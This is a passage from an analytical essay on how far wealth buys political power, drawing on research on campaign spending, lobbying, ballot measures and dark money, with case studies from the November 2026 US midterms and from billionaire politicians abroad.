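Winters's *Oligarchy* adds a reason why the rich may be powerful on one subject and fairly weak on others. He lists five sources of individual power: political rights, official position, the means of coercion, the ability to mobilise people, and wealth. Wealthy nobles in medieval Europe had to defend their property with their own castles and armed men, but in the modern United States the state protects property, so the rich have been able to disarm. Their main remaining worry is tax, and they hire lawyers,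 accountants and lobbyists, whom Winters calls an "income defense industry", to reduce what they owe.

Money is well suited to this kind of wealth defence because the courts and the tax code already exist, skilled advisers can be hired, and opponents can defeat a bill by stopping it at any one stage. Rich people can also agree on defending their wealth when they agree on nothing else, but these advantages don't give them an organisation able to govern.

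A commentary in Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, argues that the richest Americans now want more than this. It attributes the change to the "insecurity of ultra-wealth", which drives them to seek direct political power to secure their fortunes. The essay does not test that motive against others, such as ideology. But if it is right, the richest Americans share the sceptics' belief that a state can take money away.

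### Two toy models

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose that power depends on money, organisation, legitimacy and skill, each scored from 0 to 100. In an additive model, power is the sum of the four scores, so a surplus of money makes up for a shortage of anything else. In a bottleneck model, power equals the lowest score, so a surplus of one factor can't offset a shortage of another.

| Case | M | O | L | S | Sum | Smallest |
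|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated fortune | 90 | 5 | 2 | 40 | 137 | 2 |
| Isolated fortune, 10 richer | 100 | 5 | 2 | 40 | 147 | 2 |
| Poor mass movement | 5 | 50 | 40 | 45 | 140 | 5 |
| Same movement, 35 richer | 40 | 50 | 40 | 45 | 175 | 40 |

In the bottleneck model, the isolated owner gains nothing from more money, but a gift of 35 multiplies the movement's power by eight, compared with an increase of a quarter in the additive model. So money is not always less dangerous under the conditional view, which suggests watching for money that reaches a capable organisation short of cash.

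Real holders of wealth can buy some of what they lack, and how much power they gain depends on the price. Suppose someone has 100 units of money and nothing else, and a point of organisation, legitimacy or skill costs 3 units. If they keep x units and spend the rest on x points of each, then x + 9x = 100, and the bottleneck model gives a power of 10. If legitimacy costs 30 units a point, the equation becomes 37x = 100 and power falls to about 2.7. If nobody will sell legitimacy, power is zero.

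An AI system's constraints might differ from a billionaire's. It could easily have plenty of skill, and even organisation, but lack legitimacy and a legal right to its own money.

Russia's case shows that losing money matters less when money is not what limits the holder's power. The freeze covered about half of Russia's reserves, but the country still had an army, factories and income from tax and oil. The EU's defence commissioner told reporters that, as of November 2026, Ukraine expected Russia to use 10 million drones that year and 20 million in 2027, according to the Irish Times.

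### Where the three views part

If money converts readily into power, rich outsiders should often win against organised opponents. The sceptics expect them to fail or to lose what they gained. On the conditional view, success should depend mainly on what the spender has besides money. Evidence on ten questions can help decide between these three views.

1. Does campaign money win elections that the candidate would otherwise lose, or do donors mostly back likely winners?
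2. Can lobbyists and anonymous donors pass laws against organised opposition, or mainly block laws they dislike?
3. Do owners of media companies and large foundations change what people believe and what governments do?
4. Do hired soldiers stay loyal under pressure, and can a private paymaster take a country and keep it?
5. Do drug cartels control territory because they are rich, or because they have armed organisations and local support?
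6. Did the financiers who lent to kings gain command over them, or did the kings default and seize their property?
7. How often have states broken their richest citizens, and what protected those who survived?
8. How quickly can a buyer obtain skilled people, advanced technology and equipment, and which of these will nobody sell?
9. How often do states, which can spend far more than any individual, get their way through sanctions and payments?
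10. Would the owners of most of an economy's capital control its society, or could everyone else still tax and regulate them?

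## Whether money wins elections

Elections in the United States offer some of the best evidence on what money can do against organised opposition, because campaigns must disclose most of their spending and the results are clear. The candidate who spends more usually wins. People often say this happens in 90 per cent of races for the House of Representatives, though according to LegBranch's *The who, what, when, where, and why of congressional campaign spending*, that figure applies to fewer and fewer of the competitive districts.

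The share of races won by the bigger spender is weak evidence of money's effect, because donors prefer to back likely winners. Suppose donors can predict the winner in 80 of 100 races and give that candidate more, but guess blindly in the other 20. The bigger spender will then win all of the 80 and about half of the 20, or about 90 races, even if money changes no votes. CBS News' *Conservative donors injected record cash into the midterms. It didn't pay off* (2026) cites a 2024 study of thousands of House races that found a significant relationship between spending and winning, but donors' foresight alone could produce such a relationship. Spending can also seem less effective than it is. Incumbents in trouble raise more money than safe ones, so heavy spending by incumbents can look useless or even harmful.

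### Separating money from popularity

The economist Steven Levitt's *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (1994) avoided much of this problem by studying House races in which the same two candidates met more than once. A candidate's charm and a district's usual leanings stay roughly the same between these contests, so they cannot explain why the vote changed. Levitt compared the change in votes with the change in spending. He found that spending had an extremely small effect, whichever candidate spent the money, and his estimates for challengers were about a tenth of earlier ones. He told Freakonomics that doubling spending gained a candidate only about one per cent of the popular vote. Law and Other Things' *Impact of Campaign Spending on Electoral Contests* reports, apparently from the same research, that an extra $100,000 won a challenger 0.3 per cent of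 the vote and an incumbent less than 0.1 per cent.

Rematches are unusual races, since the loser of the first must have done well enough to try again. Comparing them can also mislead if a challenger becomes more popular between the two races and raises more money as a result. And it can't show what happens to candidates with hardly any money. More than 5,000 challengers ran in House general elections between 1972 and 2006, and only one who spent less than $100,000 won, according to the Institute for Free Speech (2009), a group that campaigns against limits on political money. Many of those candidates would have lost anyway, but voters can't choose someone they have never heard of. Money seems to matter partly because candidates need a minimum amount to compete, and each dollar beyond that minimum helps less.

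Experiments avoid the problem of donors' foresight because researchers choose at random which voters hear from a campaign. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate was that contact and advertising have zero effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election. Campaigns could change some minds months ahead, but the effect faded before election day. Kalla and Broockman found more persuasion in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow a party label.

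Most of these experiments tested letters, phone calls and doorstep visits, and very few tested television, where large campaigns spend most of their money. They also measured only the effect of adding some contact to a race already under way. A candidate who stopped campaigning while the opponent carried on might still lose many votes.

Other work has found larger effects, especially for candidates whom voters do not know well. In an experiment by Alan Gerber during a mayoral election in Connecticut, the challenger's margin improved by one vote for every 12 households that received the challenger's mailings, according to the research centre J-PAL. In *Political Advertising and Election Results* (2018), Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a media-market border, whose residents see different numbers of presidential television adverts. They estimated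 that increasing a party's advertising lead by one standard deviation improved its margin by about half a percentage point. The adverts seemed to work by changing which party's supporters turned out, an effect that experiments on persuasion would miss. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw found that adverts matter much more in races below the presidency.

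Brazil capped spending on mayoral campaigns in 2016, with tighter caps in some towns than in others. In *Money and Politics* (2022), Eric Avis and colleagues found that tighter caps attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy on average, and made incumbents less likely to win reelection. So money may affect who stands for office as well as how people vote.

These findings are more compatible than they look. A well-funded candidate who spends even more might gain a percentage point or two, which is enough to win a close race but not to overcome a large deficit.

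### The midterms of November 2026

The congressional and state elections of 3 November 2026 involved much larger sums. Federal races alone cost $11.87 billion, CBS News reported, and the five largest donors were all Republicans. Elon Musk gave the most. His contributions were a record for a donor who was not a candidate, according to *‘I’ve done enough’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Published totals for Musk's election spending differ because they draw on different records. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money, counted at least $445 million for federal elections, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, el multimillonario que apoyó a Donald Trump* (2026). The New York Times reached $474 million by adding state and tax-agency records to federal filings that ran to 14 October, according to Világgazdaság's *Elon Musk ezzel végleg szakít Trumppal?* (2026). Federal filings due on 3 December showed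 another $41 million from the end of the campaign, which brought the federal total to $486 million with some committees still to report, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). Adding the late $41 million to the New York Times's wider count gives about $515 million.

Nearly all of this was outside spending, meaning election spending by groups formally independent of the candidates. These are mainly super PACs, which may raise unlimited sums. Musk gave $75 million on 9 September and $83 million on 23 September to the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Republican Senate candidates. Scripps News (2026) reported that, the day after each gift, the fund sent the same amount to a group supporting Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas. Including spending by Musk's own super PAC, his support for Paxton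 came to at least $215 million.

Paxton won just under 43 per cent of the vote and lost to the Democrat, James Talarico, in a state that had not elected a Democratic senator for almost four decades. Talarico used Musk's money as a line of attack. His campaign also raised and spent more than Paxton's own campaign, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. American law gives candidates cheaper television time than outside groups before an election, so a dollar from Talarico's campaign bought more advertising than a dollar from Musk.

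Across the country, Musk backed 40 candidates with at least $100,000 each, and two won. He told a conference in November that "if I could rewind the clock, I would have spent less money". He had hoped Republicans would hold the Senate into 2029, so that Democrats could not control both chambers of Congress even if they won the next presidential election.

But a strong swing against President Trump's party affected nearly every candidate Musk supported. Voters were angry about the cost of living and the war with Iran, and a president's party usually loses ground in midterms anyway. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats ended with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and took six governorships from Republicans. Musk suggested that Republicans might have done much worse without him, and the results cannot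 rule that out. Even if his $215 million had added three points to Paxton's vote, a large effect by the standards of the research, Paxton would still have lost badly. A better test would compare Paxton with similar Republicans who had far less money behind them.

Losing also had consequences for Musk's businesses. Texas voters replaced their Republican governor, who supported Musk's projects, with Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had campaigned against generous subsidies for companies. The governor's office had overseen more than $1.6 billion in tax incentives for Musk's businesses, Scripps News reported. The day after the election, SpaceX shares fell 3.8 per cent and Tesla shares fell 3.3 per cent, although the wider market rose.

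The cryptocurrency industry, which had already won friendlier federal legislation in 2025, had a similar election. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of its $154.5 million backed losers. The industry spent $64 million trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate in Ohio, and he won. It did better in competitive primaries, where about $31 million of its $48.5 million backed winners.

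*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) reports that AI companies, their executives and their investors had given more than $180 million to political groups before the election. The centre, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, argues that these donors were copying the crypto industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that hostility from voters of both parties forced the AI groups to change tactics during the campaign. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Heavy spending on an unpopular cause may draw voters' attention to its funders.

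### Candidates who pay for themselves

Rich candidates can fund their own campaigns instead of relying on donors. In *Self-Financed Candidates in Congressional Elections* (2006), Jennifer Steen examined hundreds of races and found that candidates gained less from their own money than from money they raised. Candidates who raise money also have to recruit supporters, and they learn early whether anyone wants them to run. Steen also found that a rich candidate can deter strong rivals from entering the race. Her comparison of the two kinds of money is limited because self-financed candidates are often newcomers whom donors have already judged unpromising, and statistics can only partly correct for that.

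Self-funded candidates have had a poor record since then. Eight candidates for Congress put at least $10 million of their own money into the 2022 elections, and only one of them won, according to the St. Louis Post-Dispatch (2022). He was the only one who already held a seat.

Rick Jackson, a healthcare billionaire, provided a much more expensive test in Georgia in 2026. He entered the Republican primary for governor as an unknown, put in more than $80 million, and finished second in the first round. He told a columnist that he would not have been competitive without his money, but that voters who disliked his message would reject him however much he had (*How much for that Georgia Governor’s Mansion?*, Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). He then won the runoff against Burt Jones, whom Trump had endorsed, and by then had spent about $108 million (*How Rick Jackson spent $220M trying to become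 Georgia’s governor*, Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). An anonymous group had also spent roughly $20 million attacking Jones, and Jackson denied paying for it. His victory fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that persuasion is easier in primaries.

For the general election, Jackson paid for a campaign organisation as well as adverts. By mid-October it had made 3.5 million phone calls and knocked on 1.3 million doors, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *A dispatch from Rick Jackson’s $200 million campaign for Georgia governor* (2026). Late polls still showed a tie, and the Democrat, Keisha Lance Bottoms, won. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Keisha Lance Bottoms elected Georgia governor, nation's first Black woman governor* (2026) noted that Trump's poor ratings had weighed on Republicans across the state. Those ratings can't explain the defeat of Tom Steyer, a Democrat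 who spent $216 million of his own fortune running unsuccessfully for governor of California the same year.

The biotechnology billionaire Vivek Ramaswamy lost the Ohio governor's race to the Democrat, Amy Acton, although Trump had carried the state by about 11 points in 2024. Ramaswamy lent his campaign more than $41 million and lost by nearly eight points, according to the sharply partisan commentary *Ohio handed Vivek Ramaswamy the humiliation he deserved. Good riddance* (2026). Hindustan Times' *‘Remain committed to Ohio’* (2026) reported that he and Republican groups together spent more than $165 million on advertising. One advert showed Acton's estranged mother accusing her of lying about the abuse she had suffered as a child. The state's Republican governor condemned the advert, and IANS's *Fiery Trump acolyte Ramaswamy loses Ohio governor election after controversial ad* judged that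 it had strengthened Acton's support.

Levitt's rule of thumb gives a rough estimate of the cost of closing that gap. Each doubling of spending adds about one point to a candidate's vote and takes about one from the opponent, so an eight-point gap needs four doublings, or 16 times the original $165 million. That is about $2.6 billion, which is more than Ramaswamy's fortune of about $2.2 billion. Musk could have raised that much. But the rule comes from far cheaper House races, and nobody knows whether it holds when a campaign has already bought most of the advertising time on sale.

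### Whether money blocks better than it builds

The rich did much better in California, where voters rejected Proposition 40, the billionaire tax that Sergey Brin had been fighting, by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*. The measure would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 per cent on each billionaire's wealth, mostly to pay for health care.

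Reports vary widely on how much opponents of Proposition 40 outspent its supporters. Jefferson Public Radio reported that wealthy opponents gave $378.4 million and supporters raised $33.5 million, or about 11 to 1. WFTV gave 10 to 1, which fits the $333 million that one opposing committee raised. The Straits Times gave 250 to 1, but that would mean supporters spent only about $1.5 million. Even 11 to 1 may be too high for Proposition 40 alone, because some of the opponents' money went to promoting rival measures.

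The national swing favoured the left, so it can't explain this result. In the same election, Washington state voters upheld a 9.9 per cent tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado voters adopted higher tax rates for people with high incomes. Spending on those measures was far lower, which suggests that the billionaires' money mattered in California. But those measures taxed income rather than wealth, and California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, and its teachers' union also opposed Proposition 40. The economist John Matsusaka said before the vote that money doesn't buy people's core values but can exploit uncertainty, and that voters start listening to counterarguments when their own side is divided.

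The union behind the tax expected it to raise $100 billion. Like Brin's own contribution, the whole campaign against the tax was therefore worth the money even if it improved the opponents' chances by less than one percentage point.

Political scientists have long suspected that money is more effective at defeating ballot measures than at passing them. In *The Populist Paradox* (1999), Elisabeth Gerber found that business groups had little success passing new laws by popular vote but did better at blocking measures they disliked. An opponent only has to raise doubts, since a voter who is unsure can keep the existing law by voting no.

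California's 2022 elections seem to support this. Gambling companies spent nearly $170 million on Proposition 27, which would have legalised online sports betting, and it had 16 per cent of the vote in early returns. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Money for nothing and other tales of how California propositions fared*, supporters of Proposition 30, a tax on multimillionaires to pay for electric vehicles, outspent their opponents by five to one and lost. But the opponents of Proposition 27 had even more money than its backers, and Proposition 30 led in early polls until Governor Newsom campaigned against it. Newsom's side won on Proposition 30 with less money than its opponents and on Proposition 40 with more.

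Donors' expectations about the result also distort these comparisons. John de Figueiredo, Chang Ho Ji and Thad Kousser argued in *Financing Direct Democracy* (2011) that supporters spend most when their measure is in danger of failing, which makes their money look useless. After correcting for this in California ballot measures from 1976 to 2004, they found that spending by either side had strong effects. If they are right, the uncorrected results exaggerate how much more effective it is to spend against a measure than for it.

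In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on California's Proposition 22, which let them avoid treating their drivers as employees, and it passed easily. In 2026 the state's voters narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on people's financial assets and can be undone only by another popular vote. Its wealthy backers won a new rule, but the rule's purpose is to protect their fortunes. Such wealth defence is a much smaller achievement than governing the state.

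### Rich men who won office

Some billionaires have won office themselves. J. B. Pritzker, an heir to the Hyatt hotel fortune, spent about $170 million of his own money to become governor of Illinois in 2018. He was a Democrat in a Democratic state, had union support, and faced an unpopular Republican in another year when voters turned against Trump's party. Jackson and Ramaswamy, by contrast, spent heavily in a year when belonging to their party had become a disadvantage.

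Andrej Babiš, a Czech billionaire with a farming and chemicals business, founded a party in 2011 that drew on public anger about corruption. He became prime minister in 2017, lost office in 2021, lost a presidential election in 2023 and returned as prime minister in December 2025. He was extremely rich throughout, so wealth alone cannot explain why he won some of these contests and lost others.

Thaksin Shinawatra, a telecommunications billionaire, became prime minister of Thailand in 2001. His money helped his new party recruit sitting politicians and their local networks. He also promised cheap health care and loans for villages, then delivered them, and in 2005 his party won 375 of the 500 seats in parliament. The army overthrew him in 2006, and in 2010 Thailand's Supreme Court confiscated about $1.4 billion of his family's wealth, but parties loyal to him won the elections of 2007 and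 2011. He remained popular after losing office and much of his fortune, but his popularity did not give him control of the army.

Bidzina Ivanishvili came closer to decisive power in the country of Georgia. Forbes estimated his fortune at $6.4 billion in 2012, about two-fifths of the country's annual GDP. The same share of the American economy would be roughly $12 trillion, many times Musk's wealth. Ivanishvili used his money to unite several opposition parties in one coalition, Georgian Dream, as voters were tiring of the government. Shortly before the 2012 election, television stations broadcast videos of guards abusing prisoners, and the coalition won.

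Ivanishvili resigned as prime minister after about a year, but many observers believe he went on directing the government through people he trusted. Georgian Dream won again in 2016, 2020 and 2024, the last time amid widespread allegations of fraud. Its government used the police and the courts against protesters and opposition leaders. His fortune had helped him win one fairly open election, but after that he could rely on the power of the state, and his opponents could not match that power by raising more money.

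## Whether lobbying and anonymous spending change laws

Donors who back the losing candidate can still lobby the winner. Lobbying means trying to persuade officials directly, usually through paid specialists. Companies and other organisations reported spending about $4.4 billion on federal lobbying in the United States in 2024. Paying a legislator for a vote is a crime, so they have to spend this money on other things that might influence how legislators vote.

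### What lobbyists sell

One of these things is access. Many lobbyists used to work for members of Congress, and *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) tested whether clients were paying for their skill or for their contacts. The study followed former congressional staff from 1998 to 2008 and measured how their lobbying revenue changed when their old boss left Congress, since they then lost a contact in office but were just as skilled as before. Lobbyists who had worked for a senator brought in 24 per cent less revenue after the senator left, a loss of about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. Revenue fell within months and did not recover. The loss was large if the old boss had sat on a committee that controlled taxes or spending, and undetectable otherwise.

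These figures measure what clients will pay for access, which may differ from what that access gets them. They also suggest that access is hard to keep, since a client depends on a lobbyist for it and can lose it when a senator retires. Some lobbying work is also missing from the public record. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2020) found that lobbying firms' revenue rose by 10 to 20 per cent when they hired former congressional officials who never registered as lobbyists.

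Lobbyists also supply information and write draft legislation. Legislators have small staffs and vote on far more subjects than they can master. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) describe how heavily policymakers rely on interest groups to predict a policy's effects and find mistakes in its design. In 2013 the New York Times reported that recommendations from the bank Citigroup appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill loosening the rules on banks' trading in derivatives. The Senate never passed that bill, but in December 2014 Congress put a similar provision into a spending bill it had to pass to keep the government open.

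Delay can be valuable too. A company that would lose $100 million a year under a new rule saves $100 million for each year it delays the rule, even if the rule eventually takes effect.

### Whether the richer side wins

Most accounts of lobbying describe scandals and famous victories, which are probably not typical. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues chose lobbying organisations at random, with busier ones more likely to be picked, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had worked on. The answers produced 98 issues, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, sorted the participants into 214 sides that each wanted a particular outcome, and followed the issues for about four years to see which sides got what they wanted.

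According to the publisher's summary of Chicago Reference's *Lobbying and Policy Change*, 60 per cent of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure. A side's chances depended more on whether it was defending the existing policy than on how much money it had.

Part of the explanation is that rich and poor groups were often allies. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues note in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* that most sides included both, so a wealthy company usually faced other wealthy opponents. The study is therefore a good test of whether extra money overcomes organised opposition, but it provides less evidence about what money does when nobody is resisting. It also starts from laws that earlier lobbying had shaped. Baumgartner said of the wealthy in Pacific Standard's *K Street and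 the Status Quo*, "If they really wanted something, they probably already have it."

PPI, a Washington think tank, sees the same figures as more favourable to lobbyists. It argues that a 40 per cent success rate is very good in a city where most proposals fail, and that groups with money and patience can wait years for an opening.

Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), asked instead whose wishes the government follows. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policies from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each policy within four years. They compared the outcomes with the views of middle-income people, the views of people at the 90th percentile of income, and the positions of major interest groups. In a statistical model that included all three, affluent people and interest groups had substantial influence and average citizens had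 almost none. The Systemic Justice Project (2014) reported that a policy the affluent supported had a 45 per cent chance of becoming law, compared with about 18 per cent for one they opposed.

Critics of the method point out that affluent and middle-income people usually want the same things, which makes it hard to determine statistically whose wishes mattered. Bashir (2015) ran the method on simulated data and argued that it tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. The affluent got their way on 53 per cent of those, and the middle on 47 per cent. Gilens had found a much larger gap by counting every question on which the groups' support differed by at least 10 percentage points, even when majorities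 of both took the same side. On those questions, policy followed the preferences of the affluent and bore almost no relation to those of the middle.

Neither side of this dispute measured the influence of billionaires. "Affluent" here meant the 90th percentile of income, where a household earned about $146,000 in 2012, which many couples who both teach school could earn. Support from the affluent made a policy more likely to pass but was not decisive, since more than half the policies they supported failed, even on Gilens and Page's own figures.

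### Why a tiny effect can be worth buying

Lobbying can still pay when the stakes are large enough, as with Brin's spending against California's billionaire tax.

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, studied 538 energy policies in bills before Congress in 2007 and 2008. She tracked each policy separately because a provision can become law even if its original bill fails, as Citigroup's did. Congress enacted 45 of them. Companies do not have to report how much they spend on each policy, so Kang built a model in which coal, oil and gas, nuclear and renewable energy firms form four rival coalitions that choose how much to spend. Her best estimate was that lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by about 0.05 percentage points on average. The largest effect on any policy was about 0.4 points.

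The expected profit from lobbying is

Δp × V − s,

where Δp is the change in the policy's chance of passing, V is what the policy is worth to the company, and s is what the company spends. Kang estimated that an average policy was worth $802 million to the coal coalition, which spent about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on. The coalition therefore broke even if it moved the odds by 0.036 percentage points, or about one chance in 2,750. If it moved them by 0.09 points, the expected gain was $722,000 and the profit $430,000, or nearly $1.50 for every dollar spent. That is close to the average return Kang estimated for coal, yet the coalition would almost always have got the same result by spending nothing.

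Kang's model assumes that firms spend sensibly, and she estimates what they stood to gain or lose partly from what they spent, so the model can't independently show that lobbying pays. It also suggests that money is much more effective at blocking policies than at getting them passed. Three million dollars spent without opposition would lower a policy's chance of passing by up to 1.2 percentage points, but raise it by only 0.05. However, the estimate for opponents is imprecise, and Kang reports that the difference may disappear under another plausible version of the model.

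Lobbying seems to have had a much larger effect on the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions. It passed the House in 2009 and died in the Senate. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode used a prediction market, where traders bet on the bill's chances, to estimate how much each company stood to gain or lose, then compared those stakes with what each company spent on lobbying. They estimated that lobbying cut the bill's chances by up to 12 percentage points. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reported that the chances fell from 55 to 42 per cent, and that companies expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those expected to gain.

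The most famous estimate of lobbying's returns comes from a tax holiday in 2004. American companies had kept large foreign profits abroad because they would owe tax of up to 35 per cent on bringing them home. The American Jobs Creation Act temporarily cut the rate to 5.25 per cent. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) found that companies lobbying for the holiday received more than $220 for each dollar they spent. The calculation divides about $62 billion of tax savings by $283 million of lobbying spending, according to *$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%* (Perry, 2009).

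That division credits lobbying with the whole tax break. Lobbying that raised the holiday's chances from 50 to 60 per cent would have had an expected value of a tenth of $62 billion, or about $22 per dollar spent. Congress also had an unusual reason to act, because the World Trade Organization had ruled an American export subsidy illegal, and repealing it would save the Treasury about $50 billion that could pay for other tax cuts. Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, tried to isolate the spending that companies had aimed at the holiday. They found about $32 in tax savings for each extra dollar, and expect even this to be too high. Companies could also claim the low rate without having lobbied, so part of the benefit of each company's lobbying went to competitors. Stephen Mazza, a law professor who helped produce the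 $220 figure, told The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009) that nobody knows whether such returns are normal.

### What the crypto industry's money caused

Cryptocurrency companies combined lobbying with election spending. Their super PACs spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections, including about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and Brown lost. In July 2025 President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which gave the industry a federal framework for stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value such as one dollar. The Act requires issuers to back each token with cash or similarly safe assets.

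Brown's defeat probably had little to do with the law's passage, so it is weak evidence that the money got the law passed. He lost by about four points in a state that Trump won by about 11, so he did much better than his party's presidential candidate. If he had won, Republicans would still have held 52 Senate seats and taken over his committee. The new president also supported the industry, and his family had a stake in it.

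The money may have had more effect on Democrats who kept their seats. The bill needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, the Senate's procedure for blocking a vote, and Democrats blocked it on 8 May 2025. After negotiations, it advanced eleven days later by 66 votes to 32. The industry's money therefore decided the outcome if it changed seven of those 66 votes, whether through gratitude or fear that the industry would spend against them as it had against Brown. The voting record can't show whether it did. For example, the industry had spent about $10 million helping Ruben Gallego of Arizona, who joined the Democrats blocking the bill on 8 May but voted for the final Act.

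*Democratic sweep of Congress forces crypto lobby to rethink* (Crypto Valley Journal, 2026) reports that the Clarity Act, a broader bill on crypto markets that the industry wanted more, failed on a procedural vote in the Senate in September 2026. Fear of the industry's money was not enough to overcome Democrats' objection that the bill would let Trump profit personally from crypto. The industry's political committees had raised about $260 million for the midterms (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*). Brown then won back a seat in the Senate. So the industry got its earlier law when the president, most Republicans and a good number of Democrats were willing to pass it, but could not get the Clarity Act passed without Democratic support.

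### How a donor stays hidden

The crypto companies spent openly, but many other donors use dark money, political spending whose original donor is not publicly disclosed. A donor could hide $100 million from voters as follows.

1. The donor sets up a company with an uninformative name in a state that does not publish the names of companies' owners.
2. The company gives the money to a non-profit organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. Such groups do not have to publish their donors, and since 2020 they have not had to name them in their annual returns to the tax authority either.
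3. The non-profit passes some of the money to other non-profits of the same kind.
4. One of these groups gives money to a super PAC. The super PAC must publish its donors, but it lists only the non-profit.

The third step also helps groups get around a legal limit. Such a non-profit cannot have politics as its main activity, which many tax lawyers take to mean that it can spend up to about half its money on elections. A group with $100 million could spend $49 million on politics and grant the other $51 million to a second group for social welfare. If the second group also spends 49 per cent on politics, the total rises to about $74 million, and a third group could bring it to about $87 million. Regulators could treat such a chain as a sham, but they rarely investigate.

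Non-profits can also buy advertisements themselves. Television adverts are exempt from federal reporting if they run well before the election and don't openly tell people how to vote. Online adverts without such an instruction are exempt whenever they run, according to *Dark Money Hit a Record High of $1.9 Billion* (Massoglia, 2025). Massoglia traced $1.9 billion of dark money in the 2024 federal elections, of which $1.3 billion went through super PACs.

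Popular Information's *$1.4 billion in dark money* (2026) counted $1.4 billion in dark money for the 2026 midterms by about two weeks before election day, more than six times the figure at the same point in 2018. This count leaves out many of the television and online adverts that Massoglia included, so the two totals do not show that dark money fell. Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting from secret donors* (2026) found that the four main super PACs for congressional elections received $197.7 million from their affiliated non-profits between January 2025 and June 2026, which shows how routine the fourth step has become.

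These sums do not show that secret money wins elections. In 2024, groups supporting Democrats spent about $1.2 billion in secret money and groups supporting Republicans spent about $664 million, but Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats on track to lose their dark money ‘security blanket’* reports that defenders of the system say donors need privacy because of political violence. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1958, when it stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership lists of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation whose members faced reprisals.

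### What secrecy adds to an advertisement

Secrecy seems to make attack adverts more effective. Voters often think worse of a candidate who attacks an opponent, but they can't punish a group they have never heard of. In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler showed people an attack advert and varied its apparent sponsor. The advert was more effective when it seemed to come from an unknown group than when it seemed to come from the rival candidate, but telling viewers about the group's donors removed most of that advantage. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky similarly found that viewers who learned about a group's donors were less inclined to turn against the candidate it had attacked.

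Participants in these experiments received the donors' names along with the advert. Real voters would have to look them up or hear about them on the news, so a disclosure law would probably have a smaller effect.

Secrecy matters most when an advert would fail if people knew who paid for it. Massoglia describes the non-profit Building America's Future, which supported Trump in 2024 and reportedly received money from Elon Musk. It gave more than $35 million to super PACs that ran adverts seeming to praise Kamala Harris but falsely suggesting that her campaign supported divisive policies.

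### Whether hidden influence lasts

The largest known gift of this kind came from Barre Seid, who gave his entire Chicago electrical equipment company to the Marble Freedom Trust, a new non-profit. Leonard Leo, a lawyer who had advised Trump on his Supreme Court nominees, headed the trust. It sold the company in March 2021 for about $1.6 billion. By giving away the shares before the sale, Seid avoided capital gains tax that could have reached $400 million. The gift stayed secret until The New York Times and ProPublica revealed it in August 2022.

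The publicity did almost no harm to Leo's network. The gift was legal, so the trust kept the money and went on funding conservative groups. The gift's effect is harder to judge. Leo's best-known achievement, a conservative majority on the Supreme Court, was complete by October 2020, before the sale brought in the cash. The gift gave an experienced organisation a larger budget, and under the conditional view this is where money should have the most effect. But Seid had to give up his company to make the gift. Leo's trust now decides how to spend the proceeds, and Seid, like any donor who hides behind someone else's organisation, has no legal way to control it.

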